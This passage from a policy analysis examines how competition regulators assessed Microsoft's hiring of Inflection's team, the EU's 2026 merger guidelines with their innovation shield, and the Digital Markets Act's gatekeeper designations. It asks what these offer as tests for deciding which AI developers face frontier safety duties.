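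Microsoft argued that it had only hired people. It said that they had resigned individually, that no job offer depended on how many others accepted, and that Inflection kept Pi, its users and its intellectual property. The CMA replied that AI products soon become obsolete unless people with the right know-how keep developing them, so the development team is the core of the business. Microsoft had gained a group that already had projects and shared ways of working and could continue Inflection's consumer plans immediately. The CMA considered the team sufficient even without the license or the computing clusters.

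The same reasoning shows a weakness in laws that cover developers based on past training. After the deal, Inflection still had its models but had lost most of the people who could build the next one. A test that covers whoever "has trained" a large model, as SB 53 does, would still cover the old company after its innovation capability had moved. This matters little when the team joins Microsoft, which is hard to overlook, but a similar team could start a new lab that is easier to overlook. Microsoft itself told the CMA that AI teams had left existing companies for start-ups that grew into strong competitors.

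### Reaching a lab with little revenue

Inflection's sales were too low to meet the UK's turnover test. An alternative test is met if the two companies supply or buy the same kind of goods or services, together account for at least 25 percent of them in the UK, and the merger adds to that share. The CMA has wide discretion over what to measure, and it chose UK visits to chatbot websites in February 2024.

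On that measure Microsoft and Inflection had a combined share of 60 to 70 percent, most of it from ChatGPT. The CMA counted OpenAI's products as Microsoft's because it considered that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI through its 2019 investment. Inflection's Pi and Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, each had at most 5 percent, so without ChatGPT the combined share could not have exceeded 10 percent. The CMA could review the deal because of Microsoft's ties to OpenAI, regardless of how important Inflection was.

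Still, this flexible test let the CMA examine a lab with little revenue, whereas the European Commission had no valid way to review the Grail deal. The test would be harder to apply to a lab with no product. The CMA might then have to measure something that both companies buy, such as AI chips, and show that together they bought a quarter of the UK's supply.

In an April 2024 paper on foundation models, the CMA had already mapped more than 90 partnerships and strategic investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. Such a map helps a regulator find labs that depend on another company's money or chips, but it does not rank the labs. In March 2025, the CMA ended a separate inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI because Microsoft's influence over OpenAI had not grown into control. There was therefore no merger to review, and the CMA never had to assess OpenAI's standing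 as a developer.

### Two markets and a low bar

The CMA considered foundation models and consumer chatbots separately, both on a worldwide basis. Turning a foundation model into a chatbot takes fine-tuning, safeguards and testing that an ordinary user will not do, but businesses buy access to foundation models and adapt them.

The CMA did not draw an exact boundary around either market. Where products differ a lot, it prefers to place rivals on a continuum from strong to weak, and here it found no competition problem under any plausible market definition. The decision describes "frontier" models broadly, as models that advance the state of the art. The outcome did not depend on who made them, but a safety law needs a more exact boundary.

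The CMA had to decide whether there was a realistic prospect that the deal would substantially lessen competition. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* (2026) call this an intentionally lower and more cautious threshold than the one used in a full investigation, where harm must be more likely than not. The CMA also did not have to show that Inflection's future products would have succeeded. Clearing the deal at this stage therefore meant that the CMA considered Inflection well short of a serious rival, though it reached that view in an initial review limited to 40 working days.

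### Usage, benchmarks, compute and staff

The published decision contains few numbers about Inflection, as the table shows.

| Evidence | What the CMA published | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| UK visits to chatbot websites | Pi had 0–5 percent and ranked tenth of 14 | The exact share |
| Monthly active users | Data too incomplete to calculate shares | The trend |
| Benchmarks | Results "broadly comparable" to those of many competitors | Which rivals Inflection compared itself with |
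| Revenue | Too low for the turnover test | The amount |
| Funding | Microsoft had invested in Inflection and lent it money | The amounts, and most of what the CMA heard about Inflection's difficulties |
| Compute | A cluster that Inflection called one of the largest in the world | Details of the cluster and of future needs |
| Staff | Almost the whole team moved | The headcount and the value of the job offers |

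The CMA had no market shares for foundation models. Its analysis of that market relied partly on the chatbot evidence, because Inflection planned to offer businesses the same model that powered Pi. The offer was at an early stage, and little was public beyond a waiting list on the company's website.

The web data left out mobile apps and chatbots built into other software, and Microsoft had chosen the 14 chatbots it covered. The CMA used the figures mainly to see relative positions and trends. Pi was substantially smaller than even the ninth-ranked chatbot, and its share was roughly flat from January to April 2024 while visits to many rivals grew.

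Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was also in the 0–5 percent range in January and February, so a regulator using only those published ranges could not have told Anthropic from Inflection. In March, Claude moved into the 5–10 percent range, while Inflection's Pi did not. Growth was therefore more informative than size, but it became visible only after Anthropic had released a stronger model.

Benchmarks put Inflection much closer to the leaders. On March 7, 2024, twelve days before the deal became public, Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) reported that the company's latest model achieved more than 94 percent of GPT-4's average performance. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison wrote in *8th March 2024* (2024) that if this was true, four models had joined GPT-4's class within about a month. The other three were Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral Large.

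A good score was therefore not enough to make Inflection stand out. One competitor told the CMA that Inflection had published only a limited set of its own results, and that newer models had since matched or beaten them. Inflection considered itself a leader in emotional intelligence, but no objective test for that existed, and rivals said other chatbots had similar qualities.

The staff were the strongest evidence in Inflection's favor. Two competitors named its engineers and managers as its main advantage, and Microsoft's internal documents often praised the founders. The CMA accepted that the team was talented but concluded that Inflection "did not have any strong innovation capabilities compared to its competitors". Another source, whose name the CMA redacted, also said that other teams were as strong. The CMA's conclusion seems to conflict with its earlier finding that the team was valuable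 enough to count as a business, but both can be true if the same people were worth more inside Microsoft, with its money and customers, than at a company struggling to attract users.

A lack of money was probably part of the problem. Microsoft said subscriptions were unlikely to pay for Inflection's model development because Pi had too few users. The CMA removed most of the details about Inflection's difficulties, so outsiders cannot judge how close Inflection was to running out of money or whether new investors might have rescued it.

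### What rivals, customers and documents added

The CMA sent competing developers questionnaires that asked whether Inflection was a leading competitor and had them rank the top ten chatbots and, separately, the top ten foundation-model developers. Most gave no ranking scores, so the CMA could not calculate averages. Besides Microsoft and Inflection, respondents most often named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. One respondent named exactly those five as the leaders, while another considered only OpenAI and Google the main competitors.

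Some competitors called Inflection one of many AI companies. Others had no opinion because they did not know it well or had never assessed it. The CMA summed up the answers by calling Inflection a "peripheral competitor" that its rivals did not see as having material strengths.

The evidence from potential business customers was thinner. One had considered testing Inflection's model but thought rivals were developing faster, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could offer comparable qualities, such as personality. Another saw nothing that made Inflection stand out. The CMA withheld the number of customers it contacted and acknowledged that they could say little about Inflection's offer because it barely existed.

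Internal documents supported the same conclusion. Microsoft regularly compared its products with those of several competitors, but only a few of its documents mentioned Inflection, and none showed Microsoft responding to Inflection's plans. Another company, whose name the CMA removed, grouped Inflection with Adept, Anthropic, Character.ai, Midjourney and Stability in its documents. A few of these, from late 2022 to mid-2023, described Inflection as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Later documents tended to stress how the two companies differed.

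Those early references are interesting for a safety regulator because they show that a well-informed company had noticed Inflection as a possible AGI rival when Pi was new or did not yet exist. The company then lost interest as it learned more. The documents recorded both the early warning and the correction, which neither revenue nor web traffic would have done.

Inflection closely monitored larger developers. The CMA inferred that one rival constrained Inflection much more than the reverse. If the CMA had asked only Inflection who its competitors were, Inflection would have named leading labs, giving the false impression that it was one of them.

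The CMA found that Inflection's model offering would not exert a "material competitive constraint" on Microsoft or other suppliers. Low usage, indifferent rivals, unimpressed customers and Microsoft's documents all supported this conclusion, and the CMA judged that the good benchmark results did not outweigh them, though its decision does not give the evidence numerical weights. It reached the same conclusion about Pi, whose features competitors could easily copy if users came to value them.

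### A lab on the EU's compute line

The published decision gives no figure for training compute, but Inflection had announced one. According to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023), the company trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips with about 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

The figure is plausible. An H100 is rated at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second at the low numerical precision that Inflection mostly used. If the chips achieved 40 percent of that speed, the training would have taken

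10^25 / (5,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. Each day would have added around 3.5 percent to the total. The EU presumption applies only above 10^25, so "about 10^25" leaves the model's status open. Inflection also planned further training to make the model helpful and safe before release, and the Commission's guidelines would count that too.

Inflection-2.5 is even harder to classify. Inflection AI said the model used 40 percent of GPT-4's training compute, a total OpenAI had not published. Epoch AI estimates that total at 2.1 × 10^25, so 40 percent would be 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch nonetheless lists Inflection-2.5 at 10^25 because it assumes the better model took at least as much compute as its predecessor. If that assumption is wrong, Inflection-2.5 could have been below the threshold while its weaker predecessor was above it.

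California's threshold is ten times higher, so neither model would have made Inflection a frontier developer under SB 53. But the company said it was looking forward to using all 22,000 chips in its cluster. If these were H100s running at the same efficiency, a lab that rivals hardly noticed could have reached California's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 66 days.

A compute test and a competition test could give different results for Inflection even if both are applied correctly. The CMA asked whether customers would lose a valuable alternative. If five labs have similar models, losing one does little harm to competition. But the fifth lab still matters for safety, because someone could steal its weights or its experiments could go wrong.

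The better answer for a regulator depends on which of Toner and Fist's two meanings of "frontier" the law uses. If the aim is to learn early about new abilities, the CMA's evidence is more useful, because it suggests that Inflection was unlikely to reach them first. If the aim is to control models above a fixed level of danger, the regulator should look at the model itself, and the developer's weak market position is no reason to exempt it.

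A regulator could therefore use market evidence to add developers to its list but not to remove them. If competitors take seriously a lab that is below the compute threshold, the lab may have a better method or a hidden source of compute, and deserves a closer look. If competitors ignore a lab that is above the threshold, the regulator should test its model before lifting any duties. This will sometimes keep a harmless developer on the list, at least until the tests are done.

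### What rivals know and what they gain

Competitors can try a released product, read its benchmark results and judge its engineers, some of whom they may have worked with or tried to hire, but they usually cannot see a model that is still in training. None of the competitors the CMA asked provided evidence on whether Inflection could have improved Pi or become a stronger competitor. Few could even assess the emotional intelligence of Pi's free public version, partly because they had never evaluated it.

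They may also have reasons to mislead. A 2005 handbook from the International Competition Network (ICN), a group of national authorities, includes a warning from private lawyers that competitors may oppose a merger because it would make the market more competitive. Mullan, responding to a CMA consultation, observed that competitors commonly complain about mergers between companies at different levels of a supply chain. A developer that feared a stronger Microsoft would have had a reason to exaggerate Inflection's importance, in the hope that the CMA would block the deal. A start-up that hoped to sell its own team to a large company would have had a reason to understate it.

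This makes the lukewarm answers about Inflection more credible when they came from the first kind of competitor, which was speaking against its own interest. The CMA did not identify the respondents, so outsiders cannot tell how many were in that position.

Customers generally have less to gain from misleading an authority. In the United States, their complaints are typically the most influential of those from outsiders, according to Justus, Dunlop and colleagues (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*. But the US Department of Justice's *Sources of Evidence* cautions that customers may hesitate to contradict a company they do business with. Many AI developers rent computing power from large companies whose models compete with theirs, so a small lab asked about Microsoft or Google may be one of that company's customers.

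Microsoft and Inflection had the clearest interest in making Inflection look weak. Microsoft told the CMA that Pi was far behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.ai, Claude and Poe. Earlier in March, Inflection had told users that its model was competitive with all the world's leading ones. Both claims could be true, since Microsoft's was mostly about users and Inflection's was about benchmarks, but each company chose the measure that suited its audience.

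As in Dow/DuPont, the companies' internal documents were the main check on such bias. The CMA's guidelines and the American guidance both give more weight to documents that predate the merger plans. Inflection hardly appeared in Microsoft's earlier documents, which supported what Microsoft said during the review.

The lack of discussion of Inflection in Microsoft's files is limited evidence that Microsoft didn't see it as a rival. Under the guidelines, such a gap may prove little if a company rarely writes documents about its competitors or regularly deletes them. Microsoft did write about other rivals, which answers that concern, but it had also invested in Inflection. An investor may learn about a company through meetings and reports, and have less need to track it as a competitor.

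The CMA also questioned competitors, potential customers and some of Inflection's investors, and Suleyman briefed its staff on the company and the industry. The CMA could legally require Microsoft and Inflection to provide answers and documents. When they failed to comply fully with its notices, it extended its own deadline to cover the period from May 9 to June 12, 2024. In its decision, the CMA says it tested the evidence "rigorously" and considered its context, but does not explain how much it discounted any particular answer.

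Companies would have different incentives if a safety regulator asked the questions. A developer that already had to pay for audits would benefit if its rivals were regulated too, so it might overstate their abilities. A lab hoping to avoid regulation would play down its own work, while probably telling investors how close it was to the frontier. The regulator could usefully check the lab's answers against its investor presentations, though these are also likely to be exaggerated.

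The CMA could reasonably treat rivals' unfamiliarity with a company as a sign of weakness, because a company that rivals do not watch puts little pressure on them. A safety regulator cannot make the same inference about a secretive lab, because rivals may have no opinion of its models if nobody outside the lab has used them.

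## The EU's 2026 merger guidelines: counting comparable innovators

The CMA had no rule on how many labs like Inflection had to remain before it could clear Microsoft's deal, so it judged from the evidence. On December 7, 2026, the European Commission announced new merger guidelines that explain how it decides whether a merger would harm competition, including what evidence it considers and, for some deals, how many comparable innovators must remain. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to mergers notified from January 1, 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

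The guidelines use the term "dynamic competitive potential" for a firm's ability to compete in the future, and the April draft listed evidence for judging it. The guidelines also create an "innovation shield", a safe harbor for deals involving small innovators. The Commission will not object to a deal that meets the shield's conditions.

### From draft to final text

The European Commission published a draft on April 30 and took comments until June 26. The law firm Jones Day saw the draft as codifying policy more than changing it, because much of it restated earlier decisions and case law. Cleary Gottlieb's *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines* notes that the Commission had long examined life sciences pipelines this way.

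In September the EU's top competition official promised to make the draft clearer, according to Law360's *'Resilience,' Scale Up For Changes In EU Merger Overhaul*. The final text keeps the shield, according to the Commission's announcement, carried in EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026). The shield now covers "unproblematic mergers involving R&D projects and innovative startups", which is close to the "small innovators or R&D projects" in the Commission's summary of the draft, published by the Finnish parliament (Eduskunta, 2026).

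The announcement also lists guidance on killer acquisitions, a term that doesn't appear in the summary of the draft. The announcement doesn't give the shield's numerical conditions, so the figures below come from the draft, and the Commission may have changed them since.

### Why a firm with no sales can matter

The 2004 guidelines considered small firms with promising products in development. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the new draft also considers firms with no market share.

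Suppose customers spend €1 billion a year in a market. The leading firm sells €900 million, and an old rival with no new products sells the other €100 million. A start-up sells nothing, but it has a 30 percent chance of launching a product that would take half of the leader's sales. The leader's expected loss is

0.3 × 0.5 × €900 million = €135 million a year

That is more than the old rival's entire turnover. The leader therefore has a strong reason to improve its product before the start-up launches, and loses that reason if it buys the start-up. A test based on market share would rank the start-up last.

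The draft's summary says that dynamic competitive potential is for markets where measures such as market share are unavailable or unsuitable, for example because firms have not yet commercialized their innovations. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists research spending, patents, pipeline products, and access to critical data and technology among the factors. According to the news service ION Analytics, an earlier draft also included a company's record of innovation and a high purchase price relative to the company's turnover.

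| Factor | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending | How much a firm is committing to new products | A wasteful firm looks stronger than a frugal one |
| Patents | What a firm has already discovered | Some industries rely on secrecy instead |
| Pipeline products | What a firm may launch next | Many projects fail, and outsiders may not know about them |
| Track record | Whether a firm can finish what it starts | A new firm has none, however good its staff |
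| Access to data and technology | Whether a firm can carry out its plans | A supplier may cut off the access |
| Valuation relative to turnover | What a buyer expects the firm to become | Prices rise in a boom, whatever the firm's merits |

The valuation factor is most useful when a firm has few sales. A buyer that pays €2 billion for a company with €10 million in turnover, 200 times that turnover, must expect large future sales, valuable technology or staff, or some benefit from removing a rival. Illumina's $8 billion offer for Grail would have stood out on this measure. A safety regulator without a merger to examine could use the price that investors paid in a lab's latest funding round, but it would have to allow for general enthusiasm about AI.

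The draft also distinguishes competition over specific projects from competition between research organizations in general. In *Comments of TechFreedom* (2026), Sayyed, a former Federal Trade Commission official, explains that the first concerns overlapping projects or products in development, while the second concerns firms with important research organizations or an unusual capacity to produce new products. The European Commission had examined both in Dow/DuPont, and the shield has a separate condition for each.

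### How the innovation shield works

The draft's conditions depend on where the two merging firms overlap. The table lists them, based on Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s Draft Merger Guidelines and the “Innovation Shield”*.

| Overlap between the merging firms | Condition for the shield |
|---|---|
| None, now or expected, in the same or closely related markets and innovation spaces | No further condition |
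| One firm's research project and the other's existing business | Market share of no more than 40 percent, and at least three other firms with independent projects and similar competitive potential |
| Research projects at both firms | At least three other firms with independent projects and similar competitive potential |
| Research capabilities | Combined share below 25 percent, both in the innovation space and across the industry |
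| Supplier and customer, or closely related markets | Combined share of no more than 40 percent |

The draft adds an exception for established firms trying to catch up. If such a firm buys a start-up whose research project overlaps with the buyer's existing business, the shield can apply even if the deal fails the 40 percent limit or the three-firm count. The buyer must not be the largest firm in the market or a "gatekeeper" (a large digital platform with special duties under EU law). Wolters Kluwer gives the example of the German software company SAP buying a cloud start-up to compete better with Microsoft and Amazon.

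The exception does not cover deals in which both firms have only research projects. Wolters Kluwer finds this strange, because an early acquisition might do more to help a smaller firm catch up. The shield also depends on who the buyer is, so it is not a pure measure of a target's importance. It could cover the purchase of a start-up with an excellent project by the third-largest firm but not by the market leader. The catch-up exception reflects the Commission's political instructions, quoted by Freshfields (2026), which called for a policy "more supportive of companies scaling up in global markets".

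The condition for research capabilities is much stricter than the one for projects. If all firms are the same size, five are enough for the project condition, because a merger of two leaves three others. The capability condition requires at least nine, because the merging firms' combined share must be below 25 percent and two firms out of eight would have exactly that.

Dow/DuPont shows why the difference matters. The Commission had found five global innovators in pesticides, including Dow and DuPont, so the merger left three others. Counting those three alone would have raised no concern, yet the Commission predicted serious harm to innovation. Dow and DuPont were too large to qualify for the shield anyway, but a merger between two of five equal firms would clearly fail the 25 percent test, because together they would have 40 percent of the industry's capabilities.

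Firms do not sell anything in an innovation space, so applying the 25 percent test requires choosing a substitute for sales, such as spending, staff or patents. Dow and DuPont might have been within a 25 percent limit by their own count of patent applications but far above it by the Commission's count of high-quality patents.

### Three other research efforts, or four

American authorities have used similar counts for decades. The Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on licensing intellectual property, last revised in 2017, include a "safety zone" for agreements that affect research. The authorities will normally not challenge such an agreement if at least four independent organizations, besides the parties, have the specialized assets and the incentive to do research that is a close substitute for the parties' own.

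Their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors required only three independent research efforts. The Biden administration rescinded those guidelines. Sayyed wants a replacement and calls three "a useful baseline", but his proposed safe harbor would apply if a collaboration did not eliminate "one of only a small number of significant independent innovation efforts", without specifying the number.

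A simple calculation shows what a fourth effort adds. Suppose each project has a 60 percent chance of success and the chances are independent. The probability that at least one project succeeds is

three projects: 1 − 0.4^3 ≈ 94 percent

four projects: 1 − 0.4^4 ≈ 97 percent

If each project has a 20 percent chance of success, adding a fourth project to three raises the chance that at least one succeeds only from 49 to 59 percent. A fixed count of projects therefore protects customers much better in fields where most projects succeed than in fields such as drug discovery, where most fail.

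The EU draft requires other firms with research projects, while the American licensing test counts organizations that have the means and motive to do the research, even if they have not started. The American wording is more useful to a safety regulator that wants to know who could reach the frontier soon, but it is harder to apply because there is less evidence of an organization's ability to do research before it starts a project.

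The Commission had tried a similar count before, in a draft exemption for joint research agreements that required at least three competing efforts besides the parties' own. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright asked how companies at the start of a confidential project were supposed to know whether three others existed.

### Six labs and one acquisition

In a hypothetical case, six labs are developing AI agents that plan and run chemistry experiments. Lab A wants to buy Lab B, a start-up, and neither has a product on the market.

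| Lab | Purpose of its project | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finding new drugs | 300 |
| B | Finding new drugs | 60 |
| C | Finding new drugs | 280 |
| D | Finding new drugs | 150 |
| E | Finding new battery materials | 320 |
| F | Finding new drugs | 50 |

The shield requires three other firms with competitive potential similar to the merged lab's. In this example, the number of researchers is a rough measure of potential, and the merged lab would have 360. The Commission could define the innovation space as drug discovery alone, or as all of chemistry if the same methods work for drugs and batteries.

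| Meaning of "similar" | Rivals counted in drug discovery | Rivals counted in all chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| At least 75 percent of the merged lab's researchers (270) | 1 (C) | 2 (C, E) |
| At least 40 percent (144) | 2 (C, D) | 3 (C, D, E) |
| Any active project | 3 (C, D, F) | 4 (C, D, E, F) |

The deal meets the condition under three of the six combinations, although the labs are the same in all of them. The answer would change again if rivals were compared with the start-up instead of the merged lab. Lab F has 83 percent as many researchers as Lab B, so all four rivals would pass even the strictest size test.

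Ownership can also change the count, because the other projects must be independent of the merging firms. Suppose Lab A owns a fifth of Lab C and supplies its chips. If the Commission stopped counting Lab C, only the broadest combination would still leave three rivals. This problem is realistic in AI, where labs often depend on larger companies for money and computing power.

The Commission could also decide that the labs overlap in their research capabilities as well as their current projects. The merged lab would employ 31 percent of researchers in all chemistry and 43 percent of those in drug discovery, so it would exceed the 25 percent limit in both fields.

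Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines* predicts that the shield will have limited effect in concentrated fields such as semiconductors, because few of them have three comparable rivals. Frontier AI would probably also have too few comparable rivals on a strict reading of "similar".

### Certainty against discretion

Supporters of the shield argue that young companies need to know which deals are safe. Many start-ups depend on investors who expect to sell the company one day, and a long merger review makes a sale riskier. Sayyed similarly argues that small firms may avoid research partnerships if the law is unclear. The gain may be modest, though, because over the past ten years the Commission approved more than 99 percent of the mergers it reviewed, about 95 percent of them without conditions.

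Most of the criticism came from companies' lawyers, who doubted that the draft would provide the promised certainty. Financier Worldwide's *New era for merger control* reports that businesses and investors broadly welcomed the attention to innovation, but that some feared the wider analysis would make reviews less predictable. A&O Shearman counts six kinds of harm in the draft besides the three the Commission traditionally considered. Quinn Emanuel notes that the Commission would have discretion in weighing price against factors such as innovation, privacy and sustainability.

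Even the shield's simplest condition, that the two firms do not overlap, depends on a forecast. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Commission has sometimes looked as far as a decade ahead when examining innovation spaces. Two firms that do not overlap today may therefore lose the shield because their research might converge.

Goodwin (2026), another law firm, objects that the draft sets no date for measuring the firms' positions. A start-up might be insignificant when it signs a deal but fall outside the shield because the Commission expects it to grow quickly. Goodwin wants the Commission to use the signing date unless it can show that a later change is sufficiently certain and is unrelated to the merger.

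Fixing the date would make the shield more predictable but less effective as a safeguard, because the target of a killer acquisition is small when it is bought and would have become important later. Sayyed's standard for American guidelines seems a better compromise. It would let authorities consider future developments that are reasonably predictable from internal documents, business plans, technical roadmaps and third-party views, but not speculation.

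Consumer advocates had the opposite worry. In *Too lenient EU merger control has led to less innovation*, written for the European consumer organization BEUC, Barbini and Renié (2026) argue that mergers have on average reduced innovation and raised markups. On that view, a safe harbor for more deals needs a strong justification.

Maggiolino's *Winning the Next Round* (2026) questions the draft's focus on capabilities themselves. It compares equalizing capabilities to the salary cap in American professional basketball, which limits what each team can spend on players. Merger control does not aim to equalize capabilities, and combining them can produce innovation as well as weaken competition. Maggiolino concludes that concentrated capabilities should matter only if they weaken rivalry in innovation.

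The final text has not settled the argument over certainty. Connect Europe, the telecoms industry's association, says in *New EU Merger Guidelines must turn Europe’s competitiveness ambitions into economic reality* (2026) that the Commission must now apply the guidelines in a way that provides confidence and predictability.

### Using the criteria for safety duties

A safety regulator could borrow these factors fairly easily. It could ask developers about their research spending, planned training runs, access to chips and data, past models and latest valuation. It would give patents little weight. With this evidence, the regulator could identify a rich lab with no sales, which the revenue tests in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act would miss. A developer that spends little but has repeatedly produced strong models would also come closer to coverage, because its track record would count as evidence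 that it is an innovator.

The number of rivals would be much less useful to a safety regulator. As the Inflection case showed, a lab with many equals may matter little for competition and still be dangerous. The regulator should therefore use the comparison to decide which labs belong on its list, regardless of how many qualify.

A safety law would also need a different standard for "similar". The draft guidelines compare rivals with the merged firm, which is larger than either company that formed it. A safety law could instead compare each developer with the current leaders or with a fixed level of danger, depending on which meaning of "frontier" it uses.

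Mistakes would also be more serious in a coverage test for AI developers. A deal that falls outside the shield goes through an ordinary merger review, which usually ends in approval. A developer wrongly included by a coverage test may have to pay for audits every year, and one wrongly excluded may get no review at all. Vague criteria are therefore more tolerable in merger control, where they only decide whether an authority examines a deal more closely.

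Firms that want the shield have a reason to help the Commission find comparable rivals, but a developer that wants to avoid safety duties has a reason to play down its own work. A safety law could therefore put the burden of proof on the developer once the evidence suggests it is covered, as the EU AI Act does above its compute threshold.

Competition authorities also assess each deal once, while safety duties continue. A lab's position can change with one training run, so a law would need to require regular reassessments and allow earlier ones if a developer obtained much more computing power.

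Developers could not reliably apply such a test to themselves. In the six-lab example, Lab D would need to know the size of its competitors' secret projects to tell whether it was similar to those competitors. Only an authority with access to documents from all six labs could make the comparison, so the law would have to let that authority name the covered developers.

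## The Digital Markets Act: turning a competition assessment into a legal status

The EU already has a law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), under which the European Commission names the companies covered and keeps the list up to date. The DMA, adopted in 2022, regulates "gatekeepers", companies that run app stores, search engines, social networks or other services that many businesses depend on to reach customers. The Commission gives a company this legal status rather than ruling on a single deal, and the company owes a fixed set of duties until the Commission removes the status. A gatekeeper must, for example, let businesses that use its platform tell customers about offers elsewhere. Fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover, according to *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight to Cloud* (Kirkwood, 2026).

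### How a company gets on the list

Article 3 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets three requirements. Each would take months to prove from scratch, so the law presumes that a company meets them if it reaches certain numerical thresholds.

| Requirement | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
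| A "core platform service" that is an important gateway between businesses and end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably in the near future | Both user numbers reached in each of the last three financial years |

The Act covers ten kinds of core platform service, including browsers, operating systems, cloud computing and virtual assistants. A company that meets all the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which must designate it within 45 working days of receiving complete information. The company then has six months to comply. If a company neither notifies the Commission nor answers a request for information, the Commission can designate it on the information available.

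With its notification, the company can submit arguments that, "exceptionally", it does not meet the requirements even though it meets the numerical thresholds. The AI Act's rebuttal procedure uses the same word. The Commission can reject weak arguments within the 45 days. If the arguments "manifestly call into question" the presumption, the Commission can open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months.

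Under Article 3(8), the Commission can also investigate a company that does not meet the numerical thresholds and designate it as a gatekeeper, based on factors such as its size, its users, its access to data and how hard it is for customers to leave. The Commission aims to finish such an investigation within 12 months. If the company persistently refuses to cooperate, the Commission may decide on the facts it has. It can also designate a company that is only about to become entrenched, but only some of the duties then apply.

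The Commission must publish the list of gatekeepers, review each one at least every three years and look for new ones every year. It can reopen a designation at any time if the facts have changed substantially or the original information was wrong.

Article 13 forbids companies from dividing a service into smaller ones to stay below the thresholds. In a related dispute, Apple wanted the Commission to assess its app stores for different devices separately, but the Commission treated them as one. The General Court of the European Union announced in July 2026 that it had dismissed Apple's challenge to the App Store designation (*Digital services*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act has no rule like Article 13 for a company that trains twenty models just below its compute threshold.

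### Results and timing

Seven companies notified the Commission by early July 2023. On September 5 it designated six of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft) for 22 services. Within the same deadline, it also accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser were not important gateways despite their user numbers, so Samsung was not designated.

The table compares these decisions with the later ones and with two British designations.

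| Service | Route | Result | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok and 21 others | Met the thresholds | Designated | About two months |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge and Microsoft Advertising | Met the thresholds, then an investigation of the company's rebuttal | Not designated | A further five months |
| iPadOS | Below the thresholds, investigated | Designated | Just under eight months |
| Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure | Below the thresholds, investigated | Designated | Nearly 13 months |
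| Google search (UK) | Investigated | Designated | Nearly nine months |
| Apple's and Google's mobile platforms (UK) | Investigated | Designated | Nearly nine months |

The presumption saved a lot of time. Without it, the Commission would have had to investigate all 22 services before it could regulate any of them.

### ByteDance's challenge

ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had low turnover in the EU but qualified on its market value. It objected that most of this value came from its business in China. The General Court of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2024) rejects this objection on the grounds that the company's value and its large number of European users together reflected its financial capacity and its potential to make money from those users.

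ByteDance also described itself as a challenger whose ideas Meta and Alphabet had copied in Reels and Shorts. The court replied that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018 but had since reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram in the EU, and had grown stronger even after Reels and Shorts appeared. It found some errors in the Commission's reasoning, but none that affected the outcome. Starting from undisputed numbers was an advantage here because the decision did not depend on every step of a long argument.

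The court used a fast-track procedure and ruled in July 2024, eight months after ByteDance sued. It had refused interim measures in February, so the duties applied from March while the case continued.

ByteDance appealed, and at a hearing in May 2026 its lawyer said that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok's users also used several other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere. The Commission answered that some groups of users may still depend on TikTok (quoted in Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). ByteDance's lawyers also argued that a law meant for entrenched companies was now being applied to fast-growing challengers. According to Courthouse News, the Commission replied that the law was supposed to reach platforms before they became too powerful to challenge.

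On October 15, 2026, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing ByteDance's appeal. The opinion does not bind the court and covers only part of the company's case. ByteDance had argued that raising doubts should be enough to force a market investigation. *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) explains that Biondi would require arguments that are "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses", all submitted with the company's notification. If the company met both requirements, the Commission would have to investigate.

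Schrepel objects that this reverses ordinary competition law, where the authority has to prove its case and a company can produce new evidence in court. The objection is serious for a finding of market power, because user numbers are weak evidence that businesses have no alternative. It is weaker for a safety law, because an AI developer holds nearly all the evidence about its own models. The rule on timing would still be a problem, because evaluators may be testing a model months after its developer has to notify the regulator, and the developer should be able to use their results.

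### Services that met the numbers but were not gateways

A service can have many users without being an important gateway. Tens of millions of Europeans used Bing, but Google handled about nine in ten searches in Europe. Apple's iMessage also had many users there, but most Europeans send messages on WhatsApp. In February 2024 the Commission decided that Bing, iMessage, and Microsoft's Edge browser and advertising service were not important gateways.

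The Norwegian browser company Opera challenged the Edge decision. Edge comes installed on Windows, so people use it to download any other browser, and Opera argued that this made it a gateway regardless of how many people kept using it afterwards. The General Court rejected the challenge on September 2, 2026, more than two years after Opera filed it (Stanciuc (2026), in *Opera loses EU court fight to have Microsoft Edge labelled a gatekeeper*). The judges held that the Commission had not erred in accepting Microsoft's arguments.

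Opera's point about downloads is a good one, even though Opera lost its case. The Commission thought user numbers overstated Edge's importance, and Opera thought they missed the source of it. The case also shows why outside challenges are useful. A company will not contest its own exemption, so if a safety regulator wrongly exempts a developer, only a rival or a public-interest group is likely to go to court.

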